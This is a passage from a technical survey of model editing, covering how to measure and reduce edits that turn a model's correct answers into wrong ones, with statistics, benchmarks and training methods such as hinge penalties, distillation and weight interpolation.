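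Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT, varying the strength of its penalty on disturbing other facts by a factor of 10,000. On the ZsRE questions, the standard teacher-forced score stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, above the unedited model's 38.5%. They also measured how often the edited and original models had the same most likely next token after the question. This agreement fell from 82.6% with the strongest penalty to 29.4% with the weakest. At the usual setting it was 43.6%, which means the most likely first token had changed on more than half the questions, even though the teacher-forced score had improved by five points.

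One remedy is to compare the edited model's predictions with the original model's, rather than with a reference answer, using KL divergence or the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens. These measures also rank editing methods more consistently across datasets. When ten methods were ranked by top-token agreement on two datasets, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.28 and −0.09 for the standard scores.

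However, these measures apply the strictest standard of preservation, so they count harmless changes as damage. They use only the token right after the question, so a model counts as changed if its answer now begins with a name instead of "The". Part of the evidence for them is also weaker than it looks, because the paper assesses each measure by how closely it tracks the strength of the penalty, and a measure of drift should be expected to track a penalty on drift. Finally, the figures come from 2,000 simultaneous edits, so they don't show how much a single edit would change these outputs.

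Teacher forcing also exaggerates how well edits succeed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited models one question at a time to correct their mistakes. They scored each edit in two ways:

| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question after task instructions |
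| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Where the answer ends | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model naturally stops |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | Another language model judges the answer |

Across six editing methods and three models, average reliability on these questions was about 96% with the usual test and 39% with the realistic one (38.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat alone). Teacher forcing and cutting off the answer accounted for most of the difference. GRACE, a method that stores corrections in an added component, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% on Llama-2-7B-chat, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

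This criticism is about whether edits work, not about collateral damage. In the same single-edit experiments, locality stayed high and the paper calls the side effects minor. But a test that cuts answers short would also miss an out-of-scope answer that starts correctly and then goes wrong. Newer evaluations are moving to free generation, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it a core measure for this reason. Teacher forcing and free generation can give very different results. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* used teacher forcing to find 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B seemed to have memorised, but the model reproduced only 634 of them closely enough to count when it had to write them itself.

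### General benchmarks and ordinary text

General benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests of knowledge or common sense, detect broad damage, including the decline that can follow many successive edits. They are much less useful for small edits. On a 200-question test, one fewer correct answer lowers the score by half a percentage point, and the score doesn't change if an edit makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right.

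Likelihood on ordinary text can also reveal changes in probability that don't alter any answer. Researchers average the usual loss, $-\log p$, over the tokens of some held-out text. The exponential of this average is called *perplexity*, and it rises when the model gets worse at predicting the text overall. But an average over all tokens can hide severe damage to a few. Suppose an edit affects one token in 10,000 and divides the probability of each affected token by 150. That adds 5 to $-\log p$ for those tokens but only 0.0005 to the average, which raises perplexity by 0.05%.

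The output-vector editing paper combines near and far tests. Each edit suppresses one memorised passage by changing a few of the vectors that individual neurons add to the model's internal state. The paper tests for side effects at three levels, starting from the original weights each time.

The nearest level consists of *same-target controls*, sentences from elsewhere whose correct next token is one that the edit may suppress. They are hard negatives that a program can find, because they share an output with the edit even when their topics are unrelated. The researchers kept only cases that the unedited model predicted correctly, which left 35,065 controls for 632 edits of OLMo-7B. At the next level, they measured KL divergence on 20 random contexts per edit. At the broadest level, they tested 100 of the edits on 100 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. The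 table compares the method with an older one, REVS.

| Model and method | Correct same-target predictions broken | KL on random contexts | Rise in average $-\log p$ on Wikipedia text | Largest drop on a benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, output-vector editing, up to 5 changes | 19.31% | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-7B, output-vector editing, up to 20 changes | 53.34% | 0.0023 | 0.005 | 0.55 |
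| OLMo-7B, REVS | 4.06% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 7B, output-vector editing, up to 20 changes | 15.96% | 0.0148 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B, REVS | 12.38% | 1.06 | 0.874 | 8.77 |

On OLMo-7B, anyone who looked only at the benchmarks would have found almost nothing wrong with an edit that broke more than half of the nearest controls. On Llama 2, the near test would have misled them instead. REVS broke slightly fewer same-target predictions there than output-vector editing, but it multiplied perplexity on ordinary text by about 2.4. (The REVS settings came from another model and suited Llama 2 badly. With adjusted settings the damage was smaller but still large.)

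These edits suppress text rather than correct facts, so the percentages don't apply to factual edits. Even for suppression, the near test probably understates the damage. For each target token, the researchers sampled up to 40 contexts and kept the 20 in which the unedited model was most confident. Confident predictions tend to have a wide margin over the next most likely token, so they are less likely to flip than the predictions left out of the test.

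Every same-target control starts out correct, so the test also cannot record a positive flip, where an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one. The test suits a developer who wants to know how many right answers an edit destroys. Measuring whether the edit helped or harmed overall requires adding controls that the original model got wrong.

### Counting flips in pairs

In *paired testing*, the developer runs the original and edited models on the same cases and records both results for each case. This produces a two-by-two table like the earlier one for 1,000 cases. For example, the abstention study mentioned earlier counts lost and gained answers separately.

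McNemar's test uses only the cases that flipped. If the edit had no overall tendency to help or harm, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let $d$ be the total number of flips and $m$ the smaller of the two counts. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$P=2\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{d}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{d}$$

If the formula gives a value above 1, $P$ is set to 1. For the 30 negative and 40 positive flips in the earlier table, $P$ is about 0.28, so the rise in accuracy could easily be chance. Small control sets rarely show whether a change is due to chance. With no positive flips, five negative flips give $P=0.0625$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so at least six are needed to fall below it.

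McNemar's test checks whether the numbers of gains and losses differ, so an edit that breaks 500 answers and fixes 500 others gets $P=1$. The number of broken answers (negative flips) therefore needs reporting separately, with its own margin of error. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) does this for a different kind of update, replacing the search component that finds documents for a language model. On 3,452 questions, replacing an older keyword method with a neural one called E5 fixed 1,422 searches and broke 63. The loss was 3.9% of the 1,600 searches that had worked before, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 5.0%. The NFR, which divides by all 3,452 questions, was 1.8%.

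They also measured how many searches break when the old keyword method's settings change slightly. Of the 1,600 searches that had succeeded, these changes broke 20 or 23, depending on the settings, while the three neural replacements broke 63 to 97. Without this comparison, readers could easily blame a replacement for losses that any small adjustment would have caused.

Language models need a similar baseline because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If an unedited model answers a question correctly with probability $q$ and the developer runs it twice, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is $q(1-q)$. With $q=0.9$ on each of 1,000 questions, about 90 answers would change from right to wrong, and about 90 from wrong to right, without any edit.

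Running the original model a second time and counting the flips between its two runs shows how many flips are noise. If an edit lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8, about 180 negative flips should appear in 1,000 questions. The rerun of the original model should produce about 90, so the other 90 are the effect of the edit. A single rerun can't show which answers the edit broke. To find those, the developer has to ask both models each question several times and compare how often each gets it right.

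Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, removes nearly all of this noise, but it checks only one of the outputs that users might see. In the output-vector editing experiments, greedy decoding still recovered 14.5% of memorised passages after the edit. Generating 21 outputs by several methods raised the figure to 24.5%. This is a failure of the edit rather than collateral damage, but greedy decoding can hide broken answers in the same way.

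### What zero flips proves

Suppose that an edit flips each case independently with probability $r$. The chance of seeing no flips in $n$ cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, if none of *n* control answers flips, the 95% upper bound on the true flip rate is about 3/*n*. With zero flips in 20 controls, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). With zero in 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3%. A developer may have only five edit examples, but needs about 300 controls to show that an edit breaks fewer than one answer in a hundred, even if no control flips.

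In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, access to the weights of π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulation, the robot could turn on a stove when the instruction used familiar words, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

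Astra repaired such failures in the model's embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each token. It moved the rows for unfamiliar words, such as "cooker", towards the rows for words in the robot's standard instructions, such as "stove". The best of three sessions changed only 65 of the 257,152 rows, but Astra had up to 50 batches of practice simulations to guide it, far more feedback than a few labelled cases provide.

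Zhang and colleagues then tested the edit on 765 reworded instructions that Astra hadn't had access to:

| | Instructions | Success before | Success after | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an edited token | 335 | 74.3% | 87.5% | 48 | 4 |
| Without an edited token | 430 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 765 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 48 | 4 |

For 48 flips in one direction and 4 in the other, McNemar's test gives $P=1.3\times10^{-10}$. Pairing also narrows the 95% interval around the overall rise of 5.75 percentage points. The interval is ±1.8 points, but would be about ±3.1 if the two success rates came from separate sets of instructions.

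The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the flip rate of about 3/430, or 0.7%, when there are zero flips in 430 cases. Only 411 of the 430 had succeeded before and could become failures, so the bound on lost successes is 3/411, which also rounds to 0.7%. Both bounds assume independent cases, but many of these instructions are rewordings of the same tasks. If rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the 430 cases provide less evidence than 430 unrelated instructions would, and the true bound is higher.

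In this study, though, the structure of the edit is better evidence than the count. If an instruction contains none of the 65 tokens, the model never reads a changed row, so its output for the same images and random noise must be the same as before. Most edits to a network's inner layers offer no such guarantee, because every input passes through the changed weights. Here, only instructions that contain an edited token are at risk. The original model succeeded on 249 of these, and the edited model failed on 4 of those 249 (1.6%). Two of the four describe putting a round food container in an upper storage space.

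The study also included 360 other test runs whose instructions contained no edited tokens, so the edits could not have affected the outcomes. With the best edit, every outcome stayed the same, but with the edits from each of the other two sessions, the same failure became a success. The likely cause is small variations in how the simulator draws the scene. Replaying saved images through the original and edited models gave identical movements on all 22 inputs tested.

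### Choosing an edit and certifying it

In every session, Astra also tested its final edit on practice cases it had set aside, then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. It submitted all three edits for reworded instructions. In 13 sessions on other faults, such as changed camera views and recovery from failed grasps, it withdrew 12 of the 13 edits.

One rejected edit shows why testing the outcome matters. The edit was intended to make a robot reopen its gripper more often after closing it on nothing, and it did, raising the share of relevant actions from 5% to 15%. But total successes fell from 213 to 208 on 352 paired practice runs.

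Astra rejected 12 of 13 candidate edits, but this doesn't show that its validation was accurate, and the rejections weren't always right. It withdrew an edit meant to help with rearranged scenes and new tasks after 434 successes against 433 in 768 practice runs. On held-out cases, the same edit raised successes from 868 to 890 out of 1,484 ($P=0.045$), though most of that gain came from changes in the appearance of objects, and success with rearranged objects fell slightly. The one edit Astra kept in these 13 sessions raised success only from 48.0% to 48.7%, well within chance.

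Cases that help to choose an edit can't also certify it. Suppose a developer tries 20 candidate edits, each of which really breaks 3% of answers, and tests them all on the same 100 controls. Any one candidate has a chance of $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, of showing no flips. If the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 looks clean is

$$1-(1-0.97^{100})^{20}\approx 0.62$$

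So 62% of the time, the developer would find an edit with no observed flips and conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that it breaks at most 3% of answers. That confidence level applies to a single edit chosen before the test. With 20 candidates, the bound has to allow for 20 chances of a lucky result, so $3/n$ becomes $\ln(20/0.05)/n$, or about $6/n$. This correction works only if the developer knows how many candidates there were, which is unclear when someone repeatedly adjusts an edit after looking at its failures.

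The simpler solution is a fresh control set that nobody consults until the edit is final. That makes three sets: a preservation set for making the edit, a validation set for choosing among candidates, and a control set for the last test. Zhang and colleagues split their instructions into practice and held-out cases in advance and never returned held-out results to Astra. They report that an earlier check of the best edit on 200 held-out instructions found 6 positive flips and 2 negative ones, too few to be significant. They then tested the same edit, unchanged, on all 765. The separation was less complete in the output-vector editing study. Its main results cover all 634 memorised passages, including 240 that the researchers had used to develop the method, and they warn that this is not an untouched test set.

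## Can the training objective penalise correct-to-incorrect flips?

A control set reveals broken answers only after an edit has broken them. Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training, by adding them to what training minimises. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, set out the ideal version for updates to text classifiers. The new model should have the lowest possible loss on its training data, on condition that it gets nothing wrong that the old model got right. Training can hardly guarantee zero flips, so they relax the condition to an upper limit $C$ on the NFR. For an edit, with edit examples $E$ and a preservation set $P$, the problem becomes

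$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}L(x,y;\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{NFR}(\theta_0,\theta;P)\le C$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after the edit.

The usual way to handle such a limit is to replace it with a penalty, $\lambda\cdot\mathrm{NFR}$, in the loss. A larger $\lambda$ should mean fewer flips and a looser fit to the edit examples. But gradient descent can't use this penalty, because the number of flips changes only when a margin (the correct answer's score minus the best wrong answer's) crosses zero. The count jumps there and has no derivative, and everywhere else its derivative is zero. If a training step lowers a preservation case's margin from 0.4 to 0.39, the answer is still right and the count stays the same. Raising a flipped case's margin from −0.3 to −0.29 doesn't change the count either. The gradient therefore contains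 no information about which answers are close to flipping or how to correct those that have flipped.

### A penalty with a slope

A *hinge* penalty solves this by depending on the margin itself. For each preservation case that the original model got right, the developer adds

$$h(x)=\max\big(0,\;m-\text{margin}_\theta(x)\big)$$

to the loss, where $m$ is a safety margin. Cases that the original model got wrong add nothing. With $m=0.5$, three cases that were right before the edit give these charges:

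| Margin after the edit | Has the answer flipped? | Charge | Direction in which the penalty pushes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | No | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | No | 0.1 | Up |
| −0.3 | Yes | 0.8 | Up |

Only the last case has flipped, but the second already adds to the loss, so training starts to protect it before it flips. The total penalty also limits the number of flips. Every flipped case has a margin of zero or less, so its penalty is at least $m$, and there can be at most (total penalty)/$m$ flips. Here the limit is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the actual number is 1. If training brings the total below $m$, no answer in the preservation set has flipped.

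Choosing $m$ involves a compromise. In Jin and Ren's experiment, the model's answer to the weight-loss question led by only 0.07 before the edit. With $m=0.5$, the penalty for that case would start at 0.43, and training would push the model to become more confident about weight-loss questions, which the developer did not ask for. The developer could instead replace $m$ with the original margin wherever that is smaller. The unedited model would then start with no penalty, but an answer that led by 0.07 would have almost no safety margin.

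For a language model, the developer can apply the hinge to each token of the original answer. Under greedy decoding, the edited model repeats that answer word for word only if every token keeps a positive margin given the tokens before it. The penalty therefore also discourages harmless changes in wording, such as from "Tesla Motors" to "Tesla".

Sood (2025), in *(Don’t) Forget About It*, tested two penalties of this general type on a small neural network that predicts from personal data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with the penalties switched on after the tenth. The *flip penalty* applies to each training case that the network got right in the previous epoch and now gets wrong. The *loss-increase penalty* applies even if the answer stays right:

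$$\sum_i\max\big(0,\;L_i^{(t)}-L_i^{(t-1)}\big)$$

where $L_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on case $i$ in epoch $t$. To measure the effect, Sood counted *forgetting events* on a fixed set of held-out cases, meaning cases that a baseline model had got right and the further-trained model got wrong.

| Penalty | Forgetting events | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 78.8% |
| Flip penalty | 12 | 76.0% |
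| Loss-increase penalty | 29 | 78.3% |

Both penalties removed about 95% or more of the forgetting events, but the flip penalty lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. That left the model about as accurate as one that gave the same answer for everyone, since about 76% of the people in the dataset earn 50,000 dollars or less. Such a model would also hardly ever flip its answers. The loss-increase penalty looks more useful because it lowered accuracy by only half a point. But the study used one tabular dataset and one network design. It also counted forgetting events cumulatively, so the figures don't show how many previously correct answers the final models got wrong.

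The formula Sood prints for the flip penalty is a plain count, which has the zero gradient described above and so would not affect gradient descent. But the abstract describes a differentiable penalty with a safety margin, so the experiment presumably used something closer to a hinge.

Comparing each epoch with the previous one also makes the protection short-lived. If the loss on a case rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the penalty for that case is 0.1 in that epoch. In the next epoch the reference is 0.3, so there is no penalty if the loss stays there. The flip penalty also lasts only one epoch, because the wrong answer then becomes the reference. When editing a model, the developer can avoid this by running the original model on the preservation set once, saving the results and comparing every later step with them.

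### Copying the old model where it was right

Most research on preventing flips uses *distillation* instead, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Yan and colleagues adapted it for replacing one image classifier with another. Their *focal distillation* minimises

$$L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\sum_i\big[\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on }x_i)\big]\;D\big(z_{\text{new}}(x_i),\,z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

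The first term is the usual loss on the labelled training data. $D$ measures how far the new model's logits $z_{\text{new}}$ lie from the old model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. Every image therefore gets a basic weight $\alpha$, and those the old model got right get an extra $\beta$. With the usual settings of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, departing from the old model on an image it got right costs six times as much as departing from it by the same amount on one it got wrong. Ordinary distillation is the special case $\beta=0$, which weights the old model's mistakes and its correct answers equally. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of the sum, which would reward distance. This is evidently a slip, since the text says that the term penalises distance.)

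They tried two options for $D$, half the squared distance between the two models' logits and the KL divergence between their probabilities. The KL version reduced flips only when they divided the logits by a large number, such as 100, before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the distributions so much that the KL divergence behaves almost like the squared distance.

The main experiment used two networks of the same design, both trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first network had an error rate of 30.24%. The positive flip rates below aren't in the paper, but they follow from the relation given earlier, that the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the NFR.

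| How the new model was trained | Error rate | NFR | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Ordinary distillation on logits | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation on logits | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

When the new model had the same design and training data as the old one, focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips with hardly any loss of accuracy. But it also removed two-thirds of the positive flips, although it is meant to copy the old model mainly where that model is right. This is a hard test of selectivity, because such retraining offers little improvement to preserve. When the new model was a larger network, focal distillation cut negative flips by 40% (from 4.89% to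 2.92%) and positive flips by about 29%, so it did favour the old model's correct answers somewhat.

Distilling only from the images the old model got right works surprisingly badly. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, which excludes the other images from the distillation term, the NFR was 5.25%, worse than with ordinary distillation. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images to avoid flips. Giving the correct cases too much weight also increased flips. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 20 increased the NFR from 2.39% to 6.94%, above the untreated figure.

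#### Why extra weight on labels is not enough

The second row of the table shows a simpler method, which uses the usual loss but gives double weight to each case the old model got right. On ImageNet this lowered the NFR slightly, from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07% and the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47%. Yan and colleagues blame rote memorisation, and say it is hard to find a weight that emphasises the correct cases enough without causing it.

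A network can satisfy a doubled penalty on a training image by memorising that image, and the penalty doesn't tie its outputs on new images to the old model's. Flips on test images can then become more common even as the network fits the training images better. The old model's logits give a score for every class, so they carry more information than a label, which identifies only the correct one. If the old model scores a photograph of one finch high for two similar species and low for all others, a new model that reproduces those scores also has to learn something about which birds the old model scores similarly. That knowledge can help on photographs that neither model has seen.

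A developer who mixes a few questions with known answers into an edit's training data faces the same choice between training on the answers alone and training on the original model's scores for them. The answers alone give the model less information about the behaviour it should keep.

One of the experiments is closer to editing, because the new model started from the old one's weights. The old model had trained on half the ImageNet images in each class, and the new model trained on all of them. Without focal distillation, 3.28% of the test images were negative flips, compared with 3.98% when the new model started from scratch. Starting from the old weights therefore doesn't prevent flips by itself. Adding focal distillation lowered the rate to 2.39%, which removed only about a quarter of the remaining flips.

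### Which cases should follow the old model?

Xie and colleagues instead apply a penalty only to training cases where the new model is currently making a negative flip. They penalise either the KL divergence from the old model or the distance between the two models' internal representations. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark, then repeated this with a different random seed.

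The penalty lowered the average NFR from 4.31% to 2.99%. The largest reductions came on small test sets. On the paraphrase task MRPC, which has about 400 test cases, the NFR fell from 4.17% to 1.72%, or from about 17 flips to 7. On MNLI, with 9,800 cases, it rose from 3.56% to 4.32%, and on QNLI it rose slightly. When the new model was a larger version of BERT, the NFR fell on all seven tasks, from 4.57% to 2.91% on average. The penalised models trained for six to eight epochs rather than four to six, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

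An edited model begins as a copy of the original, so this penalty would start at zero and stay there until an answer in the preservation set flipped. A hinge penalty with a safety margin takes effect before an answer flips.

*MUSCLE* extends the idea to models that generate text. It covers the case where a developer has to retrain a task's LoRA adapter because the underlying language model has changed, for example from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method trains the retrained adapter further, comparing the adapted model's most likely token with the correct one at each position in the training text. If the token is wrong, the loss is the KL divergence from the old model's distribution, and if it is right, the loss is the divergence from the retrained model's distribution before this extra training.

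On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, this lowered the NFR for the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2 from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which the paper suggests may come from combining the knowledge of both models. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. For the change from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small models from Microsoft, the NFR on HellaSwag rose from 3.09% to 3.33%. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of school mathematics problems. Copying it barely changed the NFR of its successor, Phi 1.5, and lowered that model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

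The paper also compared different rules for when to copy the old model. These figures are for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the NFR without any treatment was 11.59%:

| When the model in training copies the old one | Change in NFR (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| When its own token is wrong | −3.97 | +4.51 |
| Always | −2.99 | +2.17 |
| When the old model's token is right | −2.29 | +1.68 |

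The last rule is the closest to focal distillation, and it did worst of the three. One likely reason is that both models already get many easy tokens right, so copying the old model there achieves little. Yan and colleagues kept a basic weight on all cases and got their worst distillation results when they were too selective or not selective enough, so the two studies agree that copying only the old model's correct outputs is a poor rule. They disagree on which rule is better, and they tested different models on different tasks.

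A developer can apply the winning rule only to the preservation cases, not to the edit examples. The original model is wrong on the edit examples by definition, so whenever the edited model still gave a wrong token, the rule would pull it back towards the original mistake.

### Making room for new answers

Another way to prevent flips is to widen the margins of existing answers before adding new alternatives. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that have to learn new classes. Adding a dog class to a classifier already trained on cats creates a new possible wrong answer for every cat photograph, which shrinks the margins on those photographs.

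During training, the method adds a fixed bonus $k$ to the logit of every new class. If cat is an old class, dog is a new one and $k=1.5$, the loss treats the two as equally likely only when cat's logit is 1.5 higher than dog's. The bonus is removed after training, which leaves the old classes with an extra margin over the new ones. Used alone, the bonus makes the model too reluctant to recognise new classes, so the method adds focal distillation from two models, the old one and a separate new one trained normally on all the classes.

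On ImageNet, with 500 old classes and 500 new ones, the NFR on the old classes fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, and the overall error rate hardly changed (32.9% before, 32.8% after). The bonus alone gave an NFR of 7.71% but raised the overall error rate to 34.1%. Focal distillation from the old model alone gave an NFR of 8.09%. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained network on a smaller dataset, CIFAR100, the method reduced the NFR from 7.08% to 3.26%.

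An edit seldom adds a class, but it can make one answer too likely, as it did when the edited T5 model said that Opel made the F-150. During training, a developer could add a bonus to the logit of "Opel" on preservation questions about other cars, so that the model has to learn to score "Ford" well above "Opel". This extrapolates from the experiments, which protected 50 to 500 classes with plentiful labelled images. Unlike the hinge penalty, the bonus is the same for all new classes, whatever the margin in each case.

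### Averaging models

*Ensembles* had the lowest NFR in the ImageNet table. To make one, the developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their logits. A single network's mistakes depend partly on chance. Averaging removes much of this variation, so two independently trained ensembles disagree less than two single networks do. Yan and colleagues found that the NFR kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off.

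Their 1.70% isn't directly comparable with the other rows, because they replaced both the old and the new network with ensembles of 16. A developer who has already released a single model can't make it an ensemble. Xie and colleagues replaced only the new model, using a majority vote among five. When the old and new models were both the smaller BERT, this reduced the average NFR from 4.31% to 1.90%, which beat distillation. With a larger new model, the average fell only from 4.57% to 3.63%, which did not beat distillation. In both studies, every answer requires running all the networks in the ensemble.

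Averaging the weights avoids this cost. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, first fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together, then mix the two sets of weights:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

This is the new model at $\alpha=0$ and the old one at $\alpha=1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ give fewer flips but eventually undo what the model learned from the update. The developer can try many values without retraining, whereas changing the strength of a training penalty requires another training run.

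These experiments used the smallest training sets of any flip-reduction study described here. One classifier sorted news articles into four topics and learnt from 120 labelled articles at first, then another 180 in the update. The other recognised 60 kinds of request to a voice assistant and learnt from 1,000 examples, then another 500. Both were versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the researchers tested each on 4,000 cases.

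| Method | Voice assistant: accuracy | Voice assistant: NFR | News: accuracy | News: NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81.8% | 0 | 85.0% | 0 |
| Retrained from the general pretrained model | 83.4% | 3.3% | 88.0% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned from the old model | 83.2% | 2.8% | 88.3% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned from the old model, with distillation | 83.5% | 1.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% |
| Interpolated weights | 83.4% | 1.4% | 88.0% | 1.5% |

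Interpolation more than halved the flips compared with retraining and kept the gain in accuracy. Distillation and a penalty on changing important weights did about as well. Averaging the weights of 16 fine-tuned models, then mixing in the old model's weights, lowered the NFR further, to 0.7% for the voice assistant and 0.9% for the news. Fine-tuning 16 times takes a lot of compute with a large dataset but much less with five edit examples.

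Interpolation works only if the new model starts from the old one's weights, as an edited model always does. The model retrained from scratch was three times as far from the old model as the fine-tuned one was, and interpolating between the retrained and old models gave high loss and poor accuracy.

The results were worse when the update added classes the old model had never seen. Accuracy on those classes fell rapidly to zero once the old weights made up most of the mixture, and for the news articles no mixture both reached the target accuracy and had fewer flips than retraining. An edit resembles this case because the original model gets every edit example wrong, so mixing in its weights restores those wrong answers along with the correct ones.

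Interpolating between the original and edited weights can undo damage that comes from training further than the edit needed, but not damage that occurs before the edit takes effect. The two-weight model from earlier shows the second case. The edit lowered the score of the edit input from 1.5 to −0.5, and it lowered the score of $(0.6,0.8)$, which should stay positive, from 0.5 to −0.7. As the weights move in a straight line from original to edited, the score of $(0.6,0.8)$ turns negative after 42% of the way, while the score of the edit input turns negative only after 75%, so no mixture gets both inputs right.

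### Searching with the flip count itself

A search can use the number of flips directly, whereas gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. A program can propose changes to some of the weights, run each candidate model on the edit examples and the preservation set, and count the corrections and flips. Suppose candidate A corrects all five edit examples but flips three preservation cases, while candidate B corrects four and flips none. If each correction adds one point and each flip subtracts one, A scores 2 and B scores 4.

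Arachne, a 2023 repair method for neural networks, belongs to this family. *HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses both failing and correctly classified examples to locate the weights to change and to evaluate repairs. The compute needed for such a search rises quickly, because every candidate has to run on every preservation case and the number of possible changes grows with the number of weights. The count is also coarse, because two candidates that break nothing score the same even if one leaves twenty answers close to flipping. A search may do better if it also scores margins.

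HypoLoop fits each edit numerically and then tests it. In some versions, a language model proposes which weights to change and which errors to emphasise. A numerical solver then minimises the sum of the error on the new measurements, the size of the weight change, and the squared change in the model's outputs on unlabelled reference inputs. HypoLoop accepts the edit only if it lowers the error in cross-validation (fitting on part of the measurements and testing on the rest) and doesn't raise the error on all the measurements so far by more than a set tolerance.

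Some of the corrections used little data, such as 21 images for estimating distances outdoors, or 8 to 16 regions for spotting new buildings in satellite photographs. In one region, HypoLoop found 2,459 of 3,266 changed pixels, compared with 1,618 for a baseline that fine-tuned a fixed set of weights, while false alarms went from 716 to 715. That is a clear improvement, but the totals are weak evidence about flips because they don't show whether the false alarms were on the same pixels.

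The acceptance test also let through edits that made predictions worse. On one of the study's 22 scientific tasks, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the basic version of HypoLoop accepted edits that raised the model's error from 0.93 to 1.13. Cross-validation on the available measurements had favoured those edits. The term that preserves outputs on reference inputs doesn't account for all of the successes, because the researchers set it to zero in the main controlled test of how to weight errors, on indoor and outdoor depth estimation.

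### With only a few edit examples

Most of these results come from training on far more than a few examples. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and the GLUE tasks have between 2,500 and 390,000 training examples each. *MUSCLE* trained on whole task datasets, and Sood's network had 32,561 cases. Even the news classifier had 300 articles, 120 of them from the old model's training data. In each study, the data used to teach the new behaviour also contained many cases that the old model got right, so a flip penalty could apply to many examples.

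A flip penalty does nothing if it is computed only on the edit examples. The original model got all of them wrong, so none can flip from correct to incorrect, and the penalty is zero however much damage the edit does elsewhere. The developer therefore has to collect a separate preservation set and label it, or at least have someone check which of the original model's answers are right.

A small preservation set can also shift the damage to inputs outside the set. Suppose the developer of the two-weight model puts only $(0.6,0.8)$ in the preservation set and applies the hinge with $m=0.5$. Once the edit has lowered the first weight by 2, the penalty reaches zero only if the second weight rises by at least 1.5. The smallest such change, shown in the last column of the earlier table, makes the answer for $(0,1)$ wrong. Plain gradient descent on the edit example would not have changed that answer,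 yet the preservation set shows no flips. If the developer had included both inputs, the penalty could not have reached zero, which would at least have revealed the conflict.

In a large network, the penalty also protects inputs whose gradients resemble those of the preservation cases, so the choice of cases matters more than if each protected only itself. Hard negatives are an obvious choice because the edit is likely to disturb them. Answers with small margins are another, since Jin and Ren found that forecasts of damage rely largely on which answers are fragile in general. But a preservation set of only these cases gives no information about the unrelated answers that edits sometimes break.

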